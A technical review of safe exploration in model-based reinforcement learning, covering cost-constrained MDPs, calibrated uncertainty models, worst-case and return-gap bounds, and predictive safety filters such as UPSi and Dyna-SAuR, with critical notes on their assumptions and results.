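# Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning: pessimistic constraints and safety enforced over sampled models

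## Learning with constraints when the dynamics are unknown

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a reinforcement learning agent learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Model-based methods add a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can try out a behaviour in simulation before trying it in the world. But the model is learned from the agent's own experience, so its predictions may be badly wrong in states the agent has not visited, and the agent often has to visit those states to improve.

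### A car that learns to drive around tyres

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) use similar tasks, in which a remote-controlled race car must reach a goal behind some tyres without hitting them, while still learning to drive. The car runs at 60 control steps a second. Its actuators and the motion-capture system lag, so a simulator built from physics formulas captures its response only approximately.

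The state $x$ holds what the controller knows about the car, such as its position and speed. The action $a$ is the command it sends. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an episode is one run of $T$ steps, after which someone returns the car to the start. Each step earns a reward and may incur a cost. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from robot navigation, where the reward is the negative distance to the target and the cost is 1 for each collision. On the real car, Vignola and colleagues used the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost.

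The car moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $f^*$ is the true dynamics function, which the agent does not know, and $w_t$ is random noise. For a policy $\pi$ and any dynamics function $f$, true or imagined, let

$$J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

be the expected total cost of an episode, and let $J_r(\pi, f)$ be the same thing for reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising $J_r(\pi, f^*)$ while keeping $J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d$. The number $d$ is the cost budget. Keeping cost apart from reward matters, because if collisions merely subtracted points, a fast enough route could pay for its crashes.

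Many algorithms for CMDPs find a policy that meets the budget by the end of training but may exceed it along the way. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real car every overshoot means a real collision. Safe exploration therefore requires safety during learning, not just at convergence. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent runs in episode $n$, then $J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d$ must hold for every $n$. The agent may drive slowly or take an unnecessary detour in episode 3, as long as it stays within the budget.

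### What a budget on average cost permits

The budget $d$ limits the average cost over runs. If a collision costs 1 and $d = 0.1$, a policy that hits one tyre in every tenth run is within budget, and so is one that drives ninety-nine clean runs and collides ten times in the hundredth. Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns the expected cost and that a single trajectory may cost more than $d$. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a policy is within budget. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues estimated a policy's cost from batches of 128 trajectories.

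A state constraint is stricter because it requires every state the system visits to lie in an allowed set. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) considers this constraint alongside two others, a limit on the total cost of each trajectory (with no averaging) and a limit on the cost of each step, and requires all of them to hold during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the expected-cost constraint is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same methods can estimate both.

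A per-step constraint becomes a cumulative one if each violation costs 1, every other step costs 0, and the budget is zero, as *FISAR* (2020) notes. With Gaussian noise, however, no policy can meet a budget of zero, because the noise has some tiny chance of throwing the car into any region. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets a tolerated probability $\alpha$ of entering an unsafe state. It assigns a cost of $1 - \alpha/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\alpha/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this caps the expected number of unsafe states among the $T+1$ states of a trajectory at $\alpha$, and hence also the probability of ever entering one. The converse does not hold, since a policy that enters the unsafe region with probability $\alpha$ but then stays there for twenty steps has an expected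 count of $20\alpha$, which violates the cumulative constraint.

### A prediction and an error bar

To judge a policy before running it, the agent needs to know how far to trust its model at each state and action. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, distinguish two sources of prediction error. The first is noise in the system, which more data cannot remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent collects more. Only epistemic uncertainty shows where the model may be wrong about the system's dynamics.

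Most of the theory uses a Gaussian process (GP), which is a probability distribution over functions. Write $z = (x, a)$ for a state and action together. The user supplies a prior mean $\mu(z)$, the best guess before any data, and a kernel $k(z, z')$, a number for how closely the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. After $n$ episodes the GP returns, for each coordinate $j$ of the next state,

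$$\mu_{n,j}(z) = \mu_j(z) + \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y}_j - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j),$$

$$\sigma_{n,j}^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_n(z).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and every input visited so far, and $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds those between all pairs of visited inputs. The vector $\mathbf{y}_j$ lists the next states observed after those inputs, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$ lists the prior mean's predictions for them, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first formula corrects the prior mean using its errors at nearby visited inputs. The second subtracts the variance explained by the data from the prior variance $k(z,z)$.

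Suppose, for example, that $k(z,z) = 1$, $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$, and the agent has a single observation. At the observed input, the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.10. At an input whose kernel value with the observed one is 0.5, it drops only to 0.87, and far away it stays at 1. The outcomes $\mathbf{y}_j$ appear only in the first formula, so with the kernel fixed, the standard deviation depends on which inputs the agent has tried but not on the outcomes it observed.

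GPs require a lot of computation with large datasets and many dimensions, so larger experiments use an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data from different starting points. The average of their predictions serves as $\mu_n(z)$ and the spread between them as the error bar $\sigma_n(z)$. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network also outputs an estimate of the noise, which keeps the noise out of the spread. The predictions agree where data are plentiful, because the networks have all fitted the same thing, and can differ elsewhere. But the networks can also all make the same mistake, so the spread can be small where the predictions are wrong. Curi and colleagues state that neural network models are not calibrated in general, though a separate recalibration step can correct their error bars.

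### Plausible models, calibration and the norm bound

The error bars define a set of candidate dynamics. The plausible models after episode $n$ are all functions that stay inside the band around the mean prediction, at every input and in every coordinate:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{ f : |f_j(z) - \mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n \sigma_{n,j}(z) \ \text{for all } z \text{ and } j \}.$$

The multiplier $\beta_n$ sets the width of the band. A model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true dynamics $f^*$ lie inside the band at all inputs and after all episodes simultaneously. Simultaneous coverage matters because an ordinary 95% interval is right about 95% of the time at an input fixed in advance, but this agent uses its data to choose where to go next, and policy optimisation tends to find the inputs where the model is too optimistic.

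Data alone cannot deliver calibration. For any finite set of observations there is a function that fits all of them and does something wild in between. The norm bound $B$ excludes such functions. Each kernel comes with a space of functions (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS) and a norm on that space that is larger for more irregular functions. The assumption is that the difference between $f^*$ and the prior mean has norm at most $B$ in each coordinate, with $B$ known. Before any data arrive, this already confines the true dynamics to within $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ of the prior mean. Once there are data, Vignola and colleagues use a known result for GPs, that the model is calibrated with

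$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\right)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates and $\gamma_{nT}$, the maximum information gain, measures how much $nT$ observations could at most reveal about a function from this space.

These bands are wide. With $B = 2$, four state coordinates, $\delta = 0.05$ and an information gain of 10, $\beta_n$ is about 7.5, so the band extends about 7.5 standard deviations to either side. The set $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains every function that fits in the band, including some that the norm bound would rule out, such as those that jump from the top edge to the bottom between neighbouring inputs. Both the width of the band and these extra functions make judging safety over $\mathcal{F}_n$ more cautious. The guarantees all depend on $B$, and it is unclear whether anyone can know $B$ for a real car.

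### Why somebody must supply a safe start

The safety budget applies from episode 0, before the agent has collected any data of its own. If every policy might crash given the prior knowledge, the agent can't justify any of them, and doing nothing isn't safe for a system such as an aircraft. Every guarantee of safety during learning therefore assumes some safe starting point, though its form varies. As and colleagues assume that the agent receives a nonempty set of policies that are safe under the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays within $d - \Delta$, for some margin $\Delta > 0$, under every dynamics function that the prior knowledge allows. Wendl and colleagues assume one cautious policy that meets the budget under every initially plausible model, and they keep it available throughout training.

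In practice, the initial safe policy comes from a simulator or from driving data collected earlier. It can perform the task poorly, as long as it generates data that let the agent certify a slightly better policy. For example, it could drive slowly around the tyres in a wide arc.

### The worst-case constraint

If $f^*$ is somewhere in $\mathcal{F}_n$ and the agent cannot tell where, the natural requirement is that a policy stay within budget wherever $f^*$ turns out to be:

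$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

This is the worst-case constraint. When the model is calibrated, $f^*$ is one of the functions over which the maximum is taken, so $J_c(\pi, f^*)$ can be no larger than the maximum, which is at most $d$. Judging a policy by such an upper bound instead of by the best estimate is called pessimism. The probability $\delta$ is the chance that the band misses the true dynamics somewhere, in which case the guarantee does not hold. This is separate from the noise between runs, which the expectation in $J_c$ averages over, so single runs can exceed the budget even when the band contains the true dynamics.

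Nobody knows how to compute the maximum exactly in a problem of realistic size. Curi and colleagues rewrite each plausible model as

$$f(z) = \mu_n(z) + \beta_n \sigma_n(z)\, \eta(z), \qquad \eta(z) \in [-1, 1]^{d_x},$$

so that choosing a model means choosing, at every input, where in the band the next state falls. That is a choice of a whole function $\eta$, and the choices interact, because pushing the car left at one step changes which inputs it meets afterwards. With a small finite set of states, dynamic programming can bound the worst case one state at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode. Continuous states need a grid, and grids grow quickly. The observation for the race car of Vignola and colleagues has 45 dimensions, and ten grid cells per dimension would make $10^{45}$ cells.

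Curi and colleagues wanted the opposite extreme, the plausible model with the *highest reward*, to encourage exploration. In that setting the policy and $\eta$ are both chosen to maximise reward, so an ordinary planner can treat $\eta$ as an extra set of controls and optimise both together. In the safety constraint, the policy should keep cost low while $\eta$ is chosen to maximise it, so every candidate policy needs its own inner search over $\eta$. Missing the most rewarding model makes exploration slightly less effective, whereas missing the most costly model makes the planner underestimate the worst-case cost, so an unsafe policy can pass the safety test.

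### From model error to cost error

We can avoid the maximum by using only the mean model and its error bars. This approach relies on an inequality that bounds the difference between a policy's true cost and the cost the model predicts. We assume that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ in each coordinate, and that the cost of each step is between 0 and $C_{\max}$.

Start by replacing the true dynamics with the model one step at a time. Let $V_t(x)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode if the car is in state $x$ and moves by the *true* dynamics. Now run the policy in the model, so that $x_{t+1} = \mu_n(x_t, a_t) + w_t$, and at each step also note where the true dynamics would have sent the car from the same place, $\tilde{x}_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$. Adding and subtracting the intermediate terms gives

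$$J_c(\pi, f^*) - J_c(\pi, \mu_n) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( V_{t+1}(\tilde{x}_{t+1}) - V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \right)\right],$$

where the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ means that the trajectory follows the model. Each term is the price of one wrong step with correct dynamics from then on. The bound therefore needs only one-step errors, and nobody has to work out how far a hundred-step prediction drifts.

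Next, bound a single term. Given $x_t$, both $x_{t+1}$ and $\tilde{x}_{t+1}$ are Gaussian with the same spread, and their centres lie $\|f^*(x_t,a_t) - \mu_n(x_t,a_t)\|$ apart. If that distance is small compared with $\sigma_w$, the two clouds of possible next states overlap almost entirely, and the expected future cost is nearly the same for both. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, made this precise. For a nonnegative function, the expectations under the two Gaussians differ by at most the function's root mean square times the smaller of 1 and the distance divided by $\sigma_w$. (Their printed proof drops a factor of two in an exponent. It does no harm here: for a quantity between 0 and $G$, a direct calculation from the overlap of the two Gaussians gives a difference of at most about $0.4\,G$ times the distance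 over $\sigma_w$.) The remaining cost $V_{t+1}$ lies between 0 and $T C_{\max}$, so each term is at most

$$T C_{\max} \, \frac{\|f^*(x_t, a_t) - \mu_n(x_t, a_t)\|}{\sigma_w}.$$

The unknown $f^*$ is still there, and calibration removes it. In every coordinate the true dynamics are within $\beta_n \sigma_{n,j}$ of the mean, so the distance is at most $\beta_n s_n(x_t, a_t)$, where $s_n(z) = \|\sigma_n(z)\|$ combines the error bars of all coordinates into one number. Summing over the episode gives the return-gap inequality:

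$$\left| J_c(\pi, f^*) - J_c(\pi, \mu_n) \right| \le \frac{C_{\max} T \beta_n}{\sigma_w} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_n(x_t, a_t) \right].$$

Given $B$ and $\sigma_w$, the agent can compute the right-hand side by simulating its own model. The same proof works for any plausible $f$ in place of $f^*$, so the predicted cost plus the right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case cost over $\mathcal{F}_n$. The agent can therefore compute this bound without searching for the worst model. As and colleagues prove a related inequality that compares an arbitrary plausible model directly with the true dynamics. Their bound has an extra factor of one plus the square root of the state dimension, and it sums the uncertainty along the true trajectory, which the agent cannot simulate.

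The factor $C_{\max}$ is the maximum cost of one step. The factor $T$ appears because one wrong step can change the cost of every later step. The sum also runs over $T$ steps, so a constant error bar produces a gap that grows with $T^2$. The factor $\beta_n$ converts a standard deviation into a bound that holds everywhere at once. It grows as data come in, so learning tightens the inequality only if $s_n$ falls faster than $\beta_n$ rises, which requires a kernel whose information gain grows slowly.

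Counterintuitively, the factor $1/\sigma_w$ makes the bound worse when there is *less* noise. Noise blurs the difference between the model's next state and the true one, while in a nearly deterministic system a small error can determine whether the car clips a tyre. A proof can avoid assuming Gaussian noise by assuming instead that the dynamics, policies and costs are Lipschitz continuous (small changes of input cause proportionally small changes of output). But errors can then multiply from step to step, so that the data requirement grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Vignola and colleagues accept the Gaussian assumption to avoid this growth.

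The constant is very large for practical purposes. The gap can never exceed $T C_{\max}$, so the inequality is informative only when the error bound $\beta_n s_n$, summed over the episode, is smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. For an episode of 100 steps with costs of at most 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 requires $\beta_n s_n$ to average at most $\sigma_w/2000$ per step. Repeated measurement at a single input shrinks a GP's standard deviation roughly like $\sigma_w/\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ measurements, so with $\beta_n = 7.5$ and one state coordinate, reaching that level takes more than 200 million measurements. A kernel that shares information between inputs reduces this number, but the reduction needed is very large. Algorithms can still use the form of the inequality, which implies that the predicted cost is least reliable for policies that spend time where the model is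 uncertain.

There are four main responses to the worst-case constraint. A safety filter leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, checks each action just before the car executes it, and replaces any that could lead to a violation. A cost penalty, based on the return-gap inequality, adds an amount proportional to $s_n$ to the predicted cost of each step, so the agent can plan with the mean model alone. Robust planning accepts only plans that satisfy the constraints under every plausible model. Sampling draws a finite number of complete dynamics functions at random and imposes the cost constraint under each. This protects the real car only if there are enough draws for one to be close to $f^*$.

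## Filters that replace unsafe actions: UPSi and Dyna-SAuR

A safety filter leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so the same filter can work with many algorithms. Most filters enforce a state constraint, so researchers testing them count violations instead of averaging costs.

### Planning a way out

An action can do no immediate harm and still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose the race car is driving at 3 m/s towards tyres 1 m away and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s². It needs 0.9 m to stop. After one control step of full throttle (a sixtieth of a second), it is 0.949 m from the tyres and needs 0.951 m to stop, so no later action can prevent a collision. A filter that checked only the car's next position would have allowed this action.

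A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. Let $a_t$ be the proposed action, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of allowed actions, and $\mathcal{T}$ the terminal set, a set of states in which some known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, $\mathcal{T}$ could be all positions at which it stands still clear of the tyres. The filter solves

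$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{H-1}} \|a_t - v_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_0 = x_t,\;\; \hat{x}_{k+1} = f(\hat{x}_k, v_k),\;\; \hat{x}_k \in \mathcal{S},\;\; v_k \in \mathcal{A},\;\; \hat{x}_H \in \mathcal{T},$$

where $v_k$ are planned actions, $\hat{x}_k$ are the states that the dynamics model $f$ predicts, and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. Among all plans that stay in the allowed set and end in the terminal set, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. The car executes only this first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. In the example, the filter would cut the throttle to about 97% of full, the most from which the car can still stop in time.

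The terminal set allows a finite plan to keep the system safe indefinitely. After the system executes the first action of a valid plan, the remaining actions followed by one action of the terminal controller form a valid plan for the next step. A system that starts with a valid plan therefore always has one, provided that the model predicts the next state correctly. If the model is wrong, the car arrives in a state that the old plan did not cover, and there may be no valid plan from there.

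### From one-step corrections to ensembles

Dalal and colleagues (2018) proposed an early filter for deep reinforcement learning, called a safety layer, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. It predicts a safety signal $q$, such as closeness to an obstacle, with a formula linear in the action, $q(x_{t+1}) \approx q(x_t) + g(x_t)^\top a_t$, where $g$ is the output of a neural network. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer shifts the action against $g$ just far enough to bring the prediction down to the limit. This takes almost no computation, but the layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can miss the braking problem above. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) describes the safety layer as having strong empirical results but no guarantee of safety or optimality.

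Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the planning filter, first for linear systems in 2018 and later for nonlinear ones. It usually used a model that engineers had derived from physics. Koller and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead in SafeMPC (2018), but Gaussian processes scale poorly with data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) learned its model with an ensemble of five networks and reported no violations, with returns comparable to competing methods. In its simulated cheetah task, doing nothing was enough to stop the system safely, but its pitch-control task required a learned backup policy.

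*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) combines an ensemble with the planning filter. In its algorithm, X-MPSC, each network predicts the next state and the variance of the noise around it. The filter surrounds the planned trajectory with ellipsoids meant to contain the noise and propagates them forward step by step to form a tube. Five networks give five tubes, and a plan counts as safe only if every tube stays in the allowed set and ends in the terminal set. Adding networks makes the filter safer but more cautious, because one network's wrong prediction can rule out a good plan.

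X-MPSC first needs about 8,000 samples from a cautious controller, which take less than three minutes to collect at 50 steps a second. In four simulated tasks, it had far fewer violations than most of the constrained learning methods that Gronauer and colleagues tested. The safety layer came close to it only on a drone task. X-MPSC still had some violations, but adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, cut them by about another factor of ten and eliminated them on the pendulum. The solver also failed to find a valid plan in up to 2% of steps, and in 39% in the worst run with a two-joint arm.

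The safety argument for X-MPSC assumes that the real trajectory stays inside the tubes or between them. Gronauer and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because the model is accurate only near its data. The width of each tube comes from one network's estimate of the noise, so a lack of data shows up only indirectly, when the tubes drift apart. The solver also searches over many plans, so it may find one that looks safe because all five networks make a similar mistake.

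### UPSi: a limit on where the filter may plan

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an explicit constraint on epistemic uncertainty. Its filter, UPSi, accepts a plan only if it stays where disagreement among the ensemble's predictions is small relative to the noise.

The first step is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. At an input $z = (x, a)$, network $i$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a noise covariance $\Sigma_i$. UPSi combines them as

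$$\bar{\Sigma} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = \bar{\Sigma}\,\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i \Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i, \qquad \hat{\Sigma} = \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^\top.$$

The matrix $\bar{\Sigma}$ estimates the noise, $\bar{\mu}$ is an average that gives more weight to networks that predict less noise, and $\hat{\Sigma}$ measures how far the networks disagree. The certainty ratio is the share of the total variance that comes from noise, averaged over the $d_x$ state coordinates:

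$$\rho(z) = \frac{1}{d_x}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\bar{\Sigma}\,(\bar{\Sigma} + \hat{\Sigma})^{-1}\right).$$

The ratio is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise. The certain set $\mathcal{C}_n$ contains all inputs whose ratio is at least a threshold $\xi$ after episode $n$. With one state coordinate, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a spread of 0.05 between the networks, the ratio is $0.01/0.0125 = 0.8$, so the input is in the set for $\xi = 0.7$ but not for $\xi = 0.9$. In general, $\xi = 0.9$ allows a spread of up to a third of the noise's standard deviation.

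Like the return-gap inequality, this criterion compares model error with noise, so it is stricter in a system with little noise. Because it averages over coordinates, a model could meet it while being entirely uncertain about one of them. With twelve coordinates and $\xi = 0.9$, this would happen if the other eleven had ratios of about 0.98.

### Tubes that contain every outcome

Inside the certain set, UPSi predicts all the states the system could reach. Gaussian noise would make this impossible, so Frauenknecht and colleagues assume bounded noise of the form $L(z)w$ with $\|w\|^2 \le \varepsilon$, where the matrix $L(z)$ sets the size of the noise in each coordinate.

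The plan starts from the known current state, so the first ellipsoid is a single point. At each later step the ellipsoid has a centre, which follows $\bar{\mu}$, and a shape matrix $P_k$, which describes its size and orientation. Three things widen it. The dynamics stretch the deviations already present, the step adds new noise, and the filter must allow for the error of treating curved dynamics as linear. Let $F_k$ be the linearised dynamics, including a feedback controller that steers the system back towards the plan. Then

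$$Q_{k+1} = (1 + s^{-1})\,F_k P_k F_k^\top + (1 + s)\,\varepsilon\bar{\Sigma}, \qquad P_{k+1} = (1 + r^{-1})\,Q_{k+1} + (1 + r)\,e_k^2 I.$$

The factors $s$ and $r$ are positive numbers chosen to make the result small. They are needed because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the filter encloses the sum in a slightly larger ellipsoid. In one dimension, the formula adds the half-widths.

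The number $e_k$ bounds the linearisation error. Without the feedback controller it is

$$e_k = \frac{\ell_{\nabla\mu}}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(P_k) + \ell_L\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\lambda_{\max}(P_k)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(P_k)$ is the square of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, $\ell_{\nabla\mu}$ limits how fast the slope of the dynamics can change, and $\ell_L$ limits how fast the noise level can change. The first term grows with the square of the tube's width, so it matters little at first and dominates later. Take one dimension with $F_k = 1$, noise of at most 0.01 per step, $\ell_{\nabla\mu} = 1$ and $\ell_L = 0$. Noise alone would give half-widths of 0.10 after ten steps and 0.20 after twenty. With the linearisation error they are 0.12 and 0.56. This is one reason to keep plans short.

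UPSi's main theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the plan. It rests on three assumptions:

- Inside the certain set, every network's noise estimate is at least as large as the true noise.
- Inside the certain set, the model is unbiased, meaning that its mean prediction equals the true mean.
- The dynamics, the noise level and the certainty ratio change smoothly, with known constants.

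UPSi's theorem depends mostly on the assumption of no bias. A calibrated GP may be wrong by up to $\beta_n\sigma_n$, and a pessimistic method allows for that error. UPSi's tube does not, because the theorem treats epistemic error inside the certain set as zero. Yet the certain set includes inputs where the networks still disagree, and the user sets the threshold $\xi$ by hand. The proof does not show that a ratio above 0.9 implies negligible bias. If all the networks make the same mistake, the ratio is high but the tube is in the wrong place.

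The filter then requires the whole tube to lie in the allowed set, its last ellipsoid to lie in the terminal set, and every state and action in the tube to be certain. The printed formula for this last condition has a small error. It requires certainty within a distance $\ell_G R$ of the planned point, where $R$ bounds the tube's extent and $\ell_G$ limits how fast the certainty ratio changes, but this covers the whole tube only if $\ell_G \ge 1$. Requiring a ratio of at least $\xi + \ell_G R$ at the planned point would fix this.

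### How the terminal set grows

A small terminal set severely restricts the agent. If the race car plans 15 steps ahead at 60 steps a second and every plan must end at a standstill, it can never go faster than about 1.25 m/s, the most speed it can lose by braking for a quarter of a second. The car could still circle the tyres, but only slowly.

UPSi enlarges the terminal set with its own successful plans. Any state inside a valid tube has a known continuation into the old terminal set, so UPSi can add the tube to the set. After the first episode, the terminal set might include states in which the car drives at 1 m/s with enough room to stop. Plans in the next episode can end in those states, which permits higher speeds. The method requires monotonic improvement, meaning that the certain set never shrinks and the noise estimates never get worse as data arrive. Otherwise, retraining could invalidate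 a plan that the enlarged set depends on. Neural networks do not guarantee either condition.

A second theorem shows that the filter always finds a valid plan if it has one at the start. It also assumes that a terminal controller keeps sufficiently small tubes inside the terminal set, and that a tube recomputed after one step fits inside the old one. Together with the assumptions above, these imply that the system never violates a state constraint.

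### The version of UPSi that ran

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the main theorem on a simulated cart with a pole. They trained an ensemble on abundant data, assumed that the smoothness constants and noise bound were known, and simulated 100,000 trajectories from one state. All stayed inside the predicted tube. The setting was designed to make the assumptions plausible, so the test checks the tube's construction but not whether the assumptions hold early in learning.

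For the learning experiments they simplified the filter, and they state that the formal guarantees no longer apply. The tested version differs in several ways:

- It omits the linearisation error and propagates the noise as an ordinary Gaussian, then cuts the tube off at a chosen size.
- It uses no feedback controller and requires certainty only along the centre of the tube.
- It replaces the terminal set by a convex shape fitted to states from which planning succeeded. Such a shape can include states between them that nobody has checked.
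- It turns the constraints into large penalties, so the solver can return a plan that violates them slightly.

When the solver finds no plan, the filter follows the last valid one. When that plan runs out, it executes the agent's proposed action unchanged, because the terminal controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set. The tube also varied in size, extending only about 1.55 standard deviations along each axis on the pendulum and just over three standard deviations on the other two tasks. A Gaussian variable exceeds 1.55 standard deviations on a given side about 6% of the time.

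The benchmarks were a pendulum with 2 state coordinates, the cart and pole with 4, and a drone with 12, each with 8 random seeds. The learning algorithm was model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared UPSi with MBPO alone, with MBPO plus X-MPSC, and with soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns without a dynamics model. They plot returns and failures as curves and do not print totals. UPSi's returns were on a par with all the baselines, and it had fewer violations than X-MPSC, with larger gains on the cart and the drone. They do give numbers for how the two filters behaved:

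| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Training steps without a valid plan, X-MPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Share of evaluation actions changed, UPSi | 10.9–52.3% | 46.4–95.8% | 80.9–100% |
| Share of evaluation actions changed, X-MPSC | 0–49.9% | 0–79.9% | 0–38.6% |
| Time per plan in training, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10.0–25.8 s |
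| Time per plan in training, X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.05 s | 4.7–37.2 s |

UPSi intervenes more often than X-MPSC and still finds a valid plan more often. This is consistent with X-MPSC approving plans in regions where its model is wrong. However, the two filters also use different solvers and tuning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the certainty constraint.

UPSi plans too slowly for most hardware. The race car needs an action every 0.017 seconds, but UPSi takes at least 0.04 seconds even on the pendulum. On the drone it takes ten seconds or more per action, which is possible only because the simulation can be paused.

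### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter inside the model

Solving an optimisation problem at every step is slow, so the filter could instead be a neural network trained in advance. But training it by trial and error on the real system would cause the failures it is meant to prevent. Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), trains the filter inside the learned dynamics model, where crashes do no damage.

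A filter trained where the model is unreliable could learn to rely on escapes that do not exist. Dyna-SAuR therefore treats leaving the certain set as a failure, just like falling over or hitting a wall. Its test for certainty is an upper limit on the entropy (a measure of spread) that lack of data leaves in the model's prediction. The filter learns to avoid real dangers and unfamiliar situations with the same reward signal:

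$$r^{\mathrm{SF}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the state is safe and the step is certain,} \\ -\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise, and the simulated run ends.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 100 and the filter's expected total reward $Q$ lies between $-100$ and 100. A higher $Q$ guarantees a longer expected time to failure:

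$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1 - Q(1-\gamma)}{2}\right).$$

A value of 0 implies at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 50 implies at least 138. The inequality applies to the exact $Q$ inside the model, but the algorithm has only a neural network's estimate of it.

The filter network divides the car's action space with a flat boundary, and the system executes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. The network outputs a vector $u$ with length between 0 and 1. Its direction determines which side of the boundary is allowed, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. If the action is a single number between $-1$ and 1, $u = 0.75$ permits only actions of at least 0.5, while $u = 0.1$ permits everything above $-0.8$. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages needless restrictions.

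The algorithm then repeatedly fits the dynamics model to the data collected so far, trains a new filter inside this model, and trains a new policy under that filter using both simulated and real steps. The real steps improve the model and enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can permit more actions.

### What Dyna-SAuR achieved and what it assumes

Eisele and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks with 10 seeds each. In one, a cart must carry its pole to a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, which requires driving fast close to the end of the track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state coordinates and 6 actions must move without falling or jumping too high. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises expected cost; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting directly with the simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method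 with no safety mechanism.

Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 on both tasks, with at most one failure per seed on the cart. Its return was the highest of the three safe methods on the cart and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return on both tasks, so safety still reduced performance somewhat. The form of the filter's output mattered most. When the network output the boundary's coefficients directly, as in DH-RL, it failed to learn a reliable filter.

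These failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. The cart required 30,000 initial steps and the walker 4,000,000, as many as in a hundred later cycles of 40,000 real steps each. The comparison is fair because the baselines received the same number of uncounted steps, but an engineer with a real robot would have to obtain those 4,000,000 steps. The data came from a stabilising controller with added noise, and every second action was random. Data logged by another controller would also work if it covered the action space densely, which is necessary because the filter approves whole halves of the action space at once.

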